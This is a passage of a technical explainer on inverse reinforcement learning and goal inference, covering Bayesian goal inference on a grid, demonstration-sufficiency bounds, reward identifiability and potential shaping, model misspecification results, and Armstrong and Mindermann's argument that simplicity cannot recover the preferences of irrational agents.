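With only three possible goals, no sampling is necessary and the whole Bayesian calculation fits on a page. A walker starts at (0,0) on an open grid and can step right, left, up or down. The goal is A at (3,0), B at (0,3) or C at (3,3), and all three are equally likely beforehand. Each step costs 1, so the value of a step is minus one, minus the distance that remains afterwards:

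$$P(\text{step} \mid \text{goal}) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\,(1 + \text{remaining distance})\big).$$

Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the walker's first step is to the right. If the goal is A, this step leaves a distance of 2 and each other step would leave 4, so the probability of stepping right is $e^{-3}/(e^{-3} + 3e^{-5})$, or 0.71. If the goal is C, right and up are equally good and the probability is 0.44. If the goal is B, it is 0.10. Since the prior is even, the probability that the goal is A is now 0.71 divided by the sum of the three probabilities, or 0.57.

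The walker then takes two more steps to the right:

| Steps right | A (3,0) | B (0,3) | C (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.81 | under 0.01 | 0.19 |

One step right nearly eliminates B, because it takes the walker away from B. C is much harder to rule out, because every step so far has also been on a shortest route to C. Each step right multiplies the odds of A against C by only 1.6. A step up would have been far more informative, since C has a probability of 0.64 after one step right and one step up.

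The walker is now standing on A, and C still has a probability of 0.19. Seeing whether the walker stops there would reveal if A is the goal, but this model has no action for stopping.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. After three steps, the probability of A is 0.89 with $\beta = 3$ but only 0.67 with $\beta = 0.5$. Increasing $\beta$ beyond 3 barely raises the probability, which can never exceed 8/9. Even a walker who never makes a mistake would choose at random between right and up at each step on the way to C, and so would go right three times with probability one in eight.

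The prior matters even more. Suppose C was eight times as likely as A or B beforehand, perhaps because C is the only café in the area. With $\beta = 1$, C is still more likely than A after three steps right, with a probability of 0.65 against 0.34. If the walker never makes a mistake, the same three steps make A and C equally likely.

The formula also assumes that the walker chooses afresh at every square, whereas Ziebart and colleagues' model assigns probabilities to whole paths. They illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turning. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model of step-by-step choice gives half to the route that begins differently and a quarter to each of the others, and these figures change for the return journey. On our grid, only one of the 20 shortest paths to C begins with three steps right. For a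 walker who never makes a mistake, the path model therefore gives A a probability of 20/21, or 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the step-by-step model. The path model is a better fit for someone who decides on a route before setting out, and the step-by-step model for someone who wanders towards the café, but three steps are too few to tell which kind of walker this is.

How much an action reveals about the goal depends on what else the expert could sensibly have done. Suppose a wall runs along the top of the walker's row, with its only gap at (3,0). Every goal now requires three steps right first, so the same steps as before leave the probabilities at one third each. The same is true of part of the driver's twelve seconds behind the cyclist. While oncoming cars filled the other lane, almost any goal would have kept the driver there. If, for two of those seconds, there had been a gap long enough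 for a tight pass but not for a wide one, and the driver had let it go, those two seconds would have revealed more than the other ten.

### Where the candidate goals come from

When actions are few, much of the answer has to come from elsewhere, and one source is other tasks. Ziebart and colleagues calculated the probability of a taxi's destination from the part of the route already driven:

$$P(\text{dest} \mid \zeta_{A \to B}) \propto \frac{\sum_{\zeta_{B \to \text{dest}}} \exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta_{A \to \text{dest}}} \exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}\, P(\text{dest}),$$

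where the top sum covers the ways of finishing the trip from the current position, $B$, and the bottom one all the ways of making it from the start, $A$. They took the prior, $P(\text{dest})$, from earlier trips. In their example, a westward route made three eastern destinations very unlikely, but it was mainly the prior that divided the remaining probability between two western ones.

A learner can also use related tasks to work out how a particular demonstrator's behaviour relates to the goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict goals from demonstrations. One of its simulated demonstrators moves a robot arm to a point a fixed fraction of the way from a reference position to the goal. If that fraction is one half, a demonstration that ends 10 centimetres to the left of the reference position means the goal is 20 centimetres to the left of it. A learner that has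 worked out the fraction from other tasks needs only one demonstration of a new task, and the experiment supplied only one. For demonstrators who move partly at random, the experiments generally supplied 100 per task. A single demonstration is therefore enough only when the behaviour is regular and the learner already knows from other tasks how it relates to the goal.

When the possible goals are too varied to list in advance, a language model can propose some. In Rational Inverse Reasoning, a method for robots, a vision-language model suggests explanations of a demonstration, and a planner then scores them. This puts a lot of general knowledge into the prior, such as that people stack cups but rarely stack eggs. However, the calculation can only rank the goals it is given. If we leave A off the list for our walker, three steps right give C a probability of 0.996, although the walker is standing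 on A. The calculation would not reveal the mistake, because three steps right are sensible for someone on the way to C.

### Learning how someone pursues each goal

All these calculations assume some model of how a person with a given goal would act, and that model may be wrong for the person being observed. Suppose our walker always goes right before going up when heading for C. Three steps right then provide no evidence for A over C. If the walker's habit is to go up first, the same steps practically rule out C. Cognitive scientists who study how people infer each other's goals often use the noisily rational model too, but it doesn't account for consistent habits like these.

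Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, replace the assumed model with a learned one. They collect demonstrations for each candidate goal and train a separate policy $\pi_g$ to imitate them. When a new, partly observed trajectory arrives, each policy predicts its actions, and the goal with the best score wins:

$$S_g = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left\lVert \pi_g(s_t) - a_t \right\rVert^2 .$$

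The score is highest when the predicted actions are closest to the observed ones. No planning is necessary at this stage.

The researchers tested GRAIL in a simulated nine-by-nine grid, with seven training demonstrations for each goal. They compared it with a system that learns the value of each action by trial and error, one goal at a time, and assumes that people act nearly optimally. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false identifications. In one test, the simulated walker always took the same one of several equally short routes. Given only the first 20% to 40% of each walk, every version of GRAIL scored 1, while the comparison system scored between 0.3 and 0.5. This test was the most favourable to imitation because the walker chose routes the same way in the training demonstrations.

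The advantage was smaller when the walker made needless turns. With six possible goals and 30% of the walk visible, GRAIL's behaviour cloning version scored 0.84, against 0.57 for the comparison system. With 10% visible, the scores were 0.42 and 0.31. When the walker took shortest routes without a particular habit, the comparison system did better with two or four goals. With six, it scored higher than the cloning version but slightly lower than a version of GRAIL with a more elaborate imitation method. Scores varied considerably between runs, so the narrower differences are weak evidence.

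GRAIL can recognise a goal from a few actions because it has already seen complete demonstrations of that goal, 42 of them in the six-goal task. It is therefore better suited to a household robot that sees the same person make breakfast every day than to one meeting a stranger. It always picks from a fixed list of goals, so it picks wrongly when the person's actual goal is not on the list. The experiments covered only simulated behaviour in unchanging surroundings.

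### Deciding when the demonstrations are enough

A robot that has seen three demonstrations could act on its best guess or ask for a fourth. The posterior offers a way to decide. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample many reward functions from it and calculate, for each sample $R_i$, how much the robot's policy would lose if that were the true reward:

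$$Z_i = V^*_{R_i} - V^{\pi}_{R_i}.$$

They sort the losses and take a high percentile, such as the 95th, moving slightly further up the list to allow for the limited number of samples. If even that loss is tolerable, the robot can proceed.

On 200 random grids with eight types of terrain, the bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration of 100 steps, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. The true loss was no higher than the bound in 98% of cases. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, of the same type as Abbeel and Ng's, would have required 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee what the new one gave after one.

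Most of that saving comes from assumptions. The older bound holds for every possible set of weights, including bizarre ones, while the new one covers only weights that are likely under the posterior, so its reliability depends on the prior and the value of $\beta$. In these tests the experimenters drew the true weights at random to match the uniform prior, which guaranteed that the prior was correct. They did test a wrong $\beta$, using a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. With $\beta$ at 50, which corresponds to a nearly perfect demonstrator, the bound was often too low. Values above 1 and up to 10 worked well.

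Focusing on likely rewards can also help the robot judge danger better. Brown and Niekum gave their method one demonstration of safe driving and three policies to rank: one that drove safely but preferred the right-hand lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. The method ranked them in that order, from safest to most dangerous. A worst-case method based on feature totals ranked the safe policy last because its lane use differed most from the demonstration. Collisions had less effect on the totals, since they take up few moments even in terrible driving.

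Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) turned the bound into a stopping rule in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They divided the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one, so that 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. The user chooses a threshold, and the robot asks for demonstrations until the bound falls below it. In a five-by-five grid with four features, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. They calculated that Abbeel and Ng's formula would require 1,624,056 demonstrations for a threshold of 0.1 on comparable grids.

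A simpler rule is to stop when the learned policy no longer changes. In simulations, this rule often stopped the robot too early, because several demonstrations in a row can carry the same information. Our walker's steps along the wall, for example, would have satisfied it. Letting the robot choose where the next demonstration took place, based on where its possible loss was greatest, reduced the number it needed by about 13%.

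Eleven people then taught the system in two simple simulated tasks. With a threshold of 0.3, it stopped after they had demonstrated actions in 22% of the states in the grid task and 25% in the driving task, while the two simpler stopping rules needed between 45% and 69%. People rated its policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from simulated teachers, who picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative examples. Between 8% and 14% of people's demonstrations were suboptimal. In simulation, the method's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% were suboptimal.

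*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that demonstrations from a finite number of imperfect experts can rule out every reward function that is wrong by more than a set margin, if each of those functions conflicts, in a precise sense, with the behaviour of at least one possible expert. The proof does not establish how many experts are needed.

A robot can pass Brown and Niekum's test, or Trinh and colleagues', without identifying the goal, because the tests measure loss only in the situations that the robot's model includes. If the model contains only ordinary traffic, waiting behind the cyclist may be our driver's best action under every likely reward function, and the bound will be close to zero. The same reward functions could still favor completely different actions when a passenger needs a hospital.

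## Why the same actions fit many goals

More recordings of ordinary traffic would not show what our driver would do on the way to hospital. A goal is identifiable if unlimited observation would single it out from every other candidate goal. The driver's goal isn't identifiable even if the driver never makes a mistake, the learner knows how the world responds to each action, and the recordings show what the driver does in every ordinary traffic situation. This is because several kinds of change to a reward function don't affect which behaviour is best.

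### Changes that leave behaviour alone

An all-zero reward function makes every action equally good, so it fits any demonstration if the learner assumes only that the expert picks one of the best actions. The learner can rule it out by also assuming that the expert would sometimes take each of the equally good actions. Under that assumption, a driver with no goal would occasionally drive off the road, unlike the expert.

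Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that a reward of zero is the only one that fits when no weighting of the available features separates the expert's actions from the alternatives. Suppose the only feature is whether our driver is braking. He brakes behind the cyclist and doesn't brake on a clear road. A positive weight would make constant braking best and a negative weight would rule braking out, so only a weight of zero fits both actions.

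Rescaling rewards creates a milder ambiguity. Doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every policy's value, which is 10 points for a constant of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. This also leaves the best policy unchanged if all runs last equally long. But if a drive ends on arrival, adding one point per second rewards the driver for taking longer, which can change the best policy.

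Potential shaping is harder to spot. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the present state and action. Now change it to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The driver collects the potential of each state on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole trajectory the changes add up to

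$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so it cancels. Only the starting state's potential remains. Every policy that starts in $s_0$ therefore loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, and a policy that was 3 points better than another is still 3 points better. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the best policies.

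For example, let a side street have a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of zero, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The driver now earns an extra 9 points for turning into the street and loses 10 for leaving it. If the driver leaves one step later, discounting reduces that loss to 9, which cancels the gain, so the detour is worth the same as before. Anyone reading the reward function would think this driver loves entering the side street and hates leaving it.

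The reward can also take almost any value in places where the expert never goes. If the driver could have taken a certain road but never did, the recordings set an upper limit on the reward there, because a high enough reward would have justified the detour. They set no lower limit, since a dull road and a lethal one would produce the same recordings. If the road is closed and no policy can reach it, there is no upper limit either. The reward can also vary where chance decides the outcome. If an action has two equally likely results, adding 10 points to one and subtracting 10 from the other leaves the expected reward unchanged, so an expert who maximises expected reward would make the same choices.

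### The locked door

An office worker always leaves the building by door A because door B is locked. Leaving through A takes 12 steps, and leaving through B would take 8. The worker's goal could be to get out quickly, losing 1 point per step. It could also be the same goal with a bonus of 5 points for using door A. While B stays locked, a robot that plans with either goal will leave through A as the worker does, so the ambiguity is harmless.

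Then someone unlocks B. B now scores higher under the first goal (−8 points against −12), but A still scores higher under the second (−7 against −8). If the worker only wanted to get out, a robot that has inferred a preference for A will walk four unnecessary steps every time. But if B is a fire exit with an alarm, the worker may have good reason to avoid it even when it is unlocked, and a robot that has inferred only a wish to get out quickly will set off the alarm.

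A learner whose model includes the lock, and which does the Bayesian calculation properly, will not conclude that the worker prefers A, because these trips are as uninformative as the walker's steps along the wall. Problems arise when a learner must settle on one reward function or when its model leaves out the lock. Suppose the model treats B as open and each trip as a noisy choice between the two routes, with $\beta = 1$. The worker would then choose A with probability 0.018 under the first goal and 0.73 under the second. One trip multiplies the odds of "prefers A" by about 41, and two trips by more than 1,600, so more recordings make this learner more confident in its mistake.

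### Which uses of the reward are safe

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly which changes to a reward function the expert's behaviour can't reveal, and compare them with the changes that make no difference to a given use of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if no undetectable change affects it. Their results on ambiguity assume unlimited data and a correct model of the expert.

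A noisily rational expert reveals more about its reward than a perfect one. If a driver with $\beta = 1$ waits 73% of the time, the learner can infer that waiting is worth 1 point more than squeezing past. A perfect driver waits every time, whether the difference is 1 point or 1,000. Skalse and Abate prove that noisily rational behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that leave every action's expected reward the same. The remaining rewards all rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

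If the expert is perfect and the learner sees all the equally good actions, the remaining rewards all have the same best policies. They can still rank the other policies differently, except in a trivial case with one state and two actions. This is a problem only for a robot that cannot do everything the expert did. Such a robot, like the cargo van that needs a longer gap in the traffic, has to choose among the options the expert rejected, and the recordings may not show how those rank.

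The guarantees stop when something changes after the learning. The table gives the consequences of each kind of change to the reward, for runs that never end:

| Change to the reward | Nothing else changes | Actions have new effects | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
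| Changing the reward for impossible moves, or shifting it between chance outcomes | Harmless | Can change the best policy | Harmless |

Unlocking door B gives an action a new effect. The discount factor can also change. If the robot in the side street example now plans with $\gamma = 0.95$, perhaps because the engineers want it to look further ahead, the 10 points for leaving count as 9.5, so the detour is penalised by half a point more than it should be. With a potential of 10,000, which is equally undetectable from the original behaviour, the excess penalty is 500 points, enough to outweigh everything else in the reward.

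Skalse and Abate prove that a small change in the surroundings can cause a large error. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies identically, to a maximum of 1. If an action's effects change even slightly in a single state, reward functions that fit the old behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart.

They illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a step to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 point for each of these moves. Another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Under either function, the walker's best choice on the slippery grid is to go right. If the grid dries out and every step goes where the walker aims it, the best choice under the second function is to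 go left.

These theorems cover only the worst case. They show that at least one reward function that fits the demonstrations is badly wrong in the new surroundings, but a learner might well choose a different one. Skalse and Abate discuss learners that favour simple reward functions. Such learners do well if the true reward function is also likely to be simple. Favouring simplicity would probably help on the grid, where −1 for straight and 2 for diagonal looks contrived. It helps much less with the doors, because "prefers A" is hardly more complicated than the truth.

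All of this also assumes that the expert discounts the future by a constant factor. Behavioural scientists often attribute other kinds of discounting to people, such as hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that, without a constant factor, the expert's behaviour is generally not enough to identify even the best policy. When experts make mistakes, it is also harder to tell whether an action reflects their goals or an error.

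### Too few recordings, or the wrong ones

A learner that has watched our driver meet three cyclists has only a rough idea of how the driver behaves around them, and three hundred more would sharpen it. Three hundred more trips past a locked door would add nothing about door B. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two shortages in a bound on how much a learner loses by using an inferred reward in new surroundings. Leaving out logarithmic factors and some conditions, it has the form

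$$\text{loss} \lesssim \frac{C_1}{N} + C_2,$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded trajectories. Doubling $N$ halves the first term. The second depends on how far good behaviour in the new surroundings turns on parts of the reward that none of the old surroundings could reveal, and $N$ has no effect on it.

Results about the first term concern sample complexity, the number of samples needed to guarantee an error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This number depends on what the learner is trying to produce. One option is to estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the demonstrations, rather than a single reward function. This accounts for the ambiguity but requires many samples.

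Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) prove in *Reward Compatibility* that in the worst case the learner must see what the expert does in every state, even if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their proof compares an expert who takes the same action everywhere with one who departs from it in one state. If the action is braking and braking is the only feature, any weight from 0 to 1 fits the first expert, but only 0 fits the second. A learner that hasn't seen the exceptional state can't tell which set of weights is right. Observing the expert in every state is feasible on a small grid but not for a car with cameras. The set of reward functions that fit the expert can also be infinite, in which case no program can list them all.

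Lazzati and colleagues propose grading reward functions instead. The score of a reward $r$ is the amount the expert loses, by the standards of $r$, through behaving as they did:

$$C(r) = J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r),$$

where $J^*(r)$ is the expected total reward of the best policy under $r$ and $J^{\pi_E}(r)$ that of the expert's policy. A score of zero means that $r$ fits perfectly. In their example, someone chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A guess of 0.99, 1 and −1 gets the order of the first two wrong, so the feasible set excludes it, but it scores only 0.01. A guess of −1, −1 and 1, which makes the soup the favourite, scores 2.

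Their algorithm takes one candidate reward and decides whether its score is below a chosen threshold. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of practice runs it needs in order to learn how the surroundings respond is of order

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Ten times as many states means roughly a hundred times as many runs. If both the rewards and the effects of actions are linear in $d$ known features, however, the requirement depends on $d$ and no longer on the number of states.

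Someone has to supply the candidates, however, and the score doesn't resolve the ambiguity among them. A guess of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, although it is wrong about both things the person didn't eat. The all-zero reward gets a perfect score of 0. Scores also shrink with the rewards, so dividing the soup-lover's rewards by 200 brings that score down to 0.01 as well. Comparing scores makes sense only for reward functions on the same scale.

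### More experts in the same place

Several demonstrators can narrow the set of possible reward functions further, even if none of them is very good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes a method in which someone states an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator is within their limit.

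Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on combinations of state and action that no earlier demonstrator covered, and the declared shortfall is small enough. Suppose rewards are scaled so that they add up to 1 across all combinations, the earlier demonstrators covered 50 combinations, and the new one spends a fifth of the (discounted) time on others. The set is then certain to shrink if the declared shortfall is below 0.2/50, or 0.004.

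The method's main weakness is its reliance on the declarations. Declarations that are too generous rule out very little, and even one that is too strict can exclude the true goal. Adding demonstrators can't rule out a constant reward, because all behavior is optimal under it, so the method needs a further rule to exclude it. If all the demonstrators work in the same building, where door B is locked, none of them can reveal anything about B.

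### Watching the expert somewhere else

Unlocking door B and watching the worker leave once would reveal more than another year of recordings. Earlier theoretical work found that two settings can be enough to pin down the reward, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Villin and colleagues address the practical question of which settings to choose when each demonstration is expensive. Their learner has a fixed list of environments and proceeds as follows:

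1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn, until the estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the next steps.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a change in each part of the reward.
3. Compare this with what the demonstrations so far have already revealed, and choose the environment with the most to add.
4. Record the expert there, update the estimate and return to step 2.

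With B locked, the calculation would give the building no credit for what it could reveal about B, however few recordings the learner had.

Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts in sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. Without the first step, the method did as well after 20 trajectories as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. With the first step, which the mathematical guarantee requires, the method needed about 60 trajectories to catch up with the version without it. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert moved at random, which showed that all the squares within reach were equally worthless.

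They also generated sets of ten environments at random. When the ten were equivalent, choosing among them brought no benefit. For sets where the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, the researchers tested the rewards inferred after 100 trajectories in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was about 0.03, whether the learner chose its environments or took them in turn, compared with 0.18 for IRL in a single environment. Behaviour cloning from one environment did slightly better than single-environment IRL, at 0.15, and was also ahead of it in more irregular sets, by 0.20 to 0.24. So inferring the goal had no advantage over copying here when the learner had seen the expert in only one setting.

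The experiments covered small simulated worlds, with rewards linear in known features and experts whose degree of randomness the learner knew. Each update also requires the learner to solve a planning problem for every environment it has used, which takes a lot of computation in larger worlds. The method can only choose from the environments on its list, so if door B is locked in all of them, the second term of the bound does not change.

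The informative setting for our driver has a cyclist ahead, a gap that is slightly too tight and a passenger who needs to get to a hospital. Nobody can arrange that on a real road. A driving simulator could provide it, but a driver who knows the cyclist isn't real may treat the 1.5 metres differently.

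## What can be inferred when the expert makes mistakes

One Saturday our driver sets out for the supermarket, which is to the right at a junction, but turns left toward the office out of habit. A learner that treats every action as intended will infer that the driver wanted to go to the office. A learner that assumes the expert is noisily rational can allow for an occasional slip, but the driver makes this one every Saturday, so after a few weeks that learner will also infer that the office is the goal. To avoid this error, a learner has to know which actions are mistakes, and the recordings don't label them.

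### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function $R$, which is the person's goal, and a planner $p$, which turns that goal into actions and includes all the person's skills, errors and biases. The person's policy is then $\pi = p(R)$. The learner observes only $\pi$, but the paper assumes it observes the complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation.

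"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner produces $\pi$ whatever goal it receives. The driver's goal could therefore be the supermarket, the office or anywhere else. Watching the office worker after someone unlocked door B doesn't narrow down the worker's goal either, because for every goal there is also a planner that produces the new behaviour. It would help if the learner could assume that the worker chooses well.

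Three of the possible pairs are degenerate, meaning that they fit the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing. The table compares them with the ordinary explanation of the left turn:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Follows habit at familiar junctions | 0 | 1 |
| Indifferent | Turns left whatever the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
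| Reversed greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

All four predict a left turn. The indifferent planner turns left regardless of the reward. The greedy planner picks left because 1 is greater than 0, and the reversed planner picks left because −1 is less than 0.

The choice of explanation matters once a robot drives the car and pursues the inferred goal. With the indifferent pair, it has no reason to go anywhere. With the greedy pair, it drives to the office, because everything the driver does counts as intended. With the reversed pair, it turns right, which happens to be correct this morning, but it also avoids everything else the driver does, including braking for cyclists.

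The robot can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one, measured by the true goal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and others, which shows that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function. Whatever a policy gains under a reward function $R$, it loses under the opposite function, $-R$, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst policies. At least one of them must therefore be half the gap or more. If rewards at the junction run from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A robot that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 whether the driver wants left or right, and no other rule can guarantee less.

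### Why simplicity does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, so scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the same preference would solve the similar problem in goal inference. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description.

Suppose the shortest program that produces all of the driver's behaviour is a million characters long. No planner–reward pair can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward produces that same behaviour. The degenerate pairs add only a line or two to that program, such as "ignore the goal and do this" or "score 1 for doing this", so they are among the shortest explanations.

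A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose we negate both the reward and the planner in the ordinary explanation, so that the driver wants to avoid the supermarket but the planner pursues the opposite of any goal it receives. The two negations cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the ordinary explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for every product and person. People also disagree about what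 counts as a mistake, and in a study by Slovic and Tversky some changed their minds after hearing an argument. But even if the ordinary explanation is shorter than Armstrong and Mindermann think, it can't be much shorter than the behaviour itself, so at best it is about as short as the degenerate ones.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of the driver and the degenerate pairs take millions of characters. The result therefore applies only to languages that, like ordinary programming languages, can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign. This exception helps little, because the designer of the special language would already need to know what the driver wants. Counting a program's running time as well as its length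 doesn't remove the problem either.

### What ordinary knowledge adds

A learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. One normative assumption is that people rarely want the opposite of everything they do. Another is that someone who groans and turns the car round has probably made a mistake, and without some assumption of this kind the learner couldn't treat the groan as evidence of one.

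A poker hand illustrates the problem. Alice has a full house and can lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Examining Alice's brain might reveal which goal she has, if her reasoning uses an estimate based on the cards rather than on Bob's manner. But the observer would still have to know which part of her brain represents the cards.

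People routinely make such judgements about each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. The theorem is therefore less discouraging in practice, since hardly anyone would take the reversed greedy account of the driver seriously. Ordinary knowledge helps much less with close cases. If someone buys a doughnut every day and regrets it every evening, sensible people will disagree about how much of this is taste and how much is weakness.

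Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. This learner can predict the person perfectly but has no method for working out what the person wants. Copying the table would reproduce the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, the learner must separate the goal from the errors, and the goal it infers depends on its model of the errors. For a learner without the complete table, more data would improve predictions but would not remove the need for that model.

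One reply is to infer narrower goals rather than everything a person values, a distinction Christiano also drew. A navigation system only has to infer that the driver is going to the supermarket, and the driver can correct it at the next junction. It still has to treat the left turn as a mistake, but a wrong guess delays the driver by only a few minutes. This works less well when the system acts for a long time without correction, or when the person can't judge the result. Another reply is to build in a model of particular errors, which raises the question of how accurate that model has to be.

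### How wrong the model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the model of the expert are harmless when data are unlimited. The answer depends on the model and on what the learner needs from the inferred reward.

A learner that assumes a noisily rational expert and needs only to find the best policy will succeed if the real expert takes every action occasionally and the best action most often in each state. The probabilities don't have to follow the exponential formula, so it doesn't matter whether the driver waits behind the cyclist 60% or 99% of the time. Random slips are therefore fairly harmless, unlike the Saturday turn, where the most frequent action is the wrong one.

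If the learner also needs to rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the value of $\beta$, because a wrong value just multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. This applies only when a single $\beta$ describes the expert everywhere, which excludes a driver who is careful at junctions and careless on open roads. It also assumes unlimited data. With only three steps of data, the choice of $\beta$ considerably changed the probabilities for our walker.

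A learner that assumes a perfect expert has no guarantee if the expert differs from that assumption in any way. No standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions do. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), a summary for general readers, Skalse and Abate call the discount factor result somewhat surprising, because researchers often choose it fairly arbitrarily.

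In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a very wrong goal, though two years earlier they had expected only a slightly wrong one. The paper uses the same distance between reward functions as their work on ambiguity, where rewards that rank policies in opposite orders are 1 apart and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be 0.5 away from the true one, because potential shaping cancels out only at the right discount factor. The same is true for an error in how the environment responds to actions.

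Small errors in the record of what the expert does can be even worse. Suppose $\beta = 1$. A driver for whom waiting is worth 0.02 more than squeezing past waits 50.5% of the time, and one for whom it is worth 0.02 less waits 49.5% of the time. Their goals are opposites, but it would take tens of thousands of observations to tell them apart reliably. Skalse and Abate prove that under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, nearly identical behaviour can come from two rewards whose distance from each other is arbitrarily close to 1.

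In this example the mistake may not matter much, since a driver who waits half the time may barely care. But the same figures would also fit a very error-prone driver who cares a great deal, and in that case the mistake would matter. Like Skalse and Abate's results on ambiguity, these theorems describe only the worst case. The error may usually be smaller, especially if the learner favours simple rewards, but experiments are needed to find out how often.

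### Building in a bias, or learning one

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who have false beliefs or whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer. It uses Bayesian inference to estimate the preferences and the bias together.

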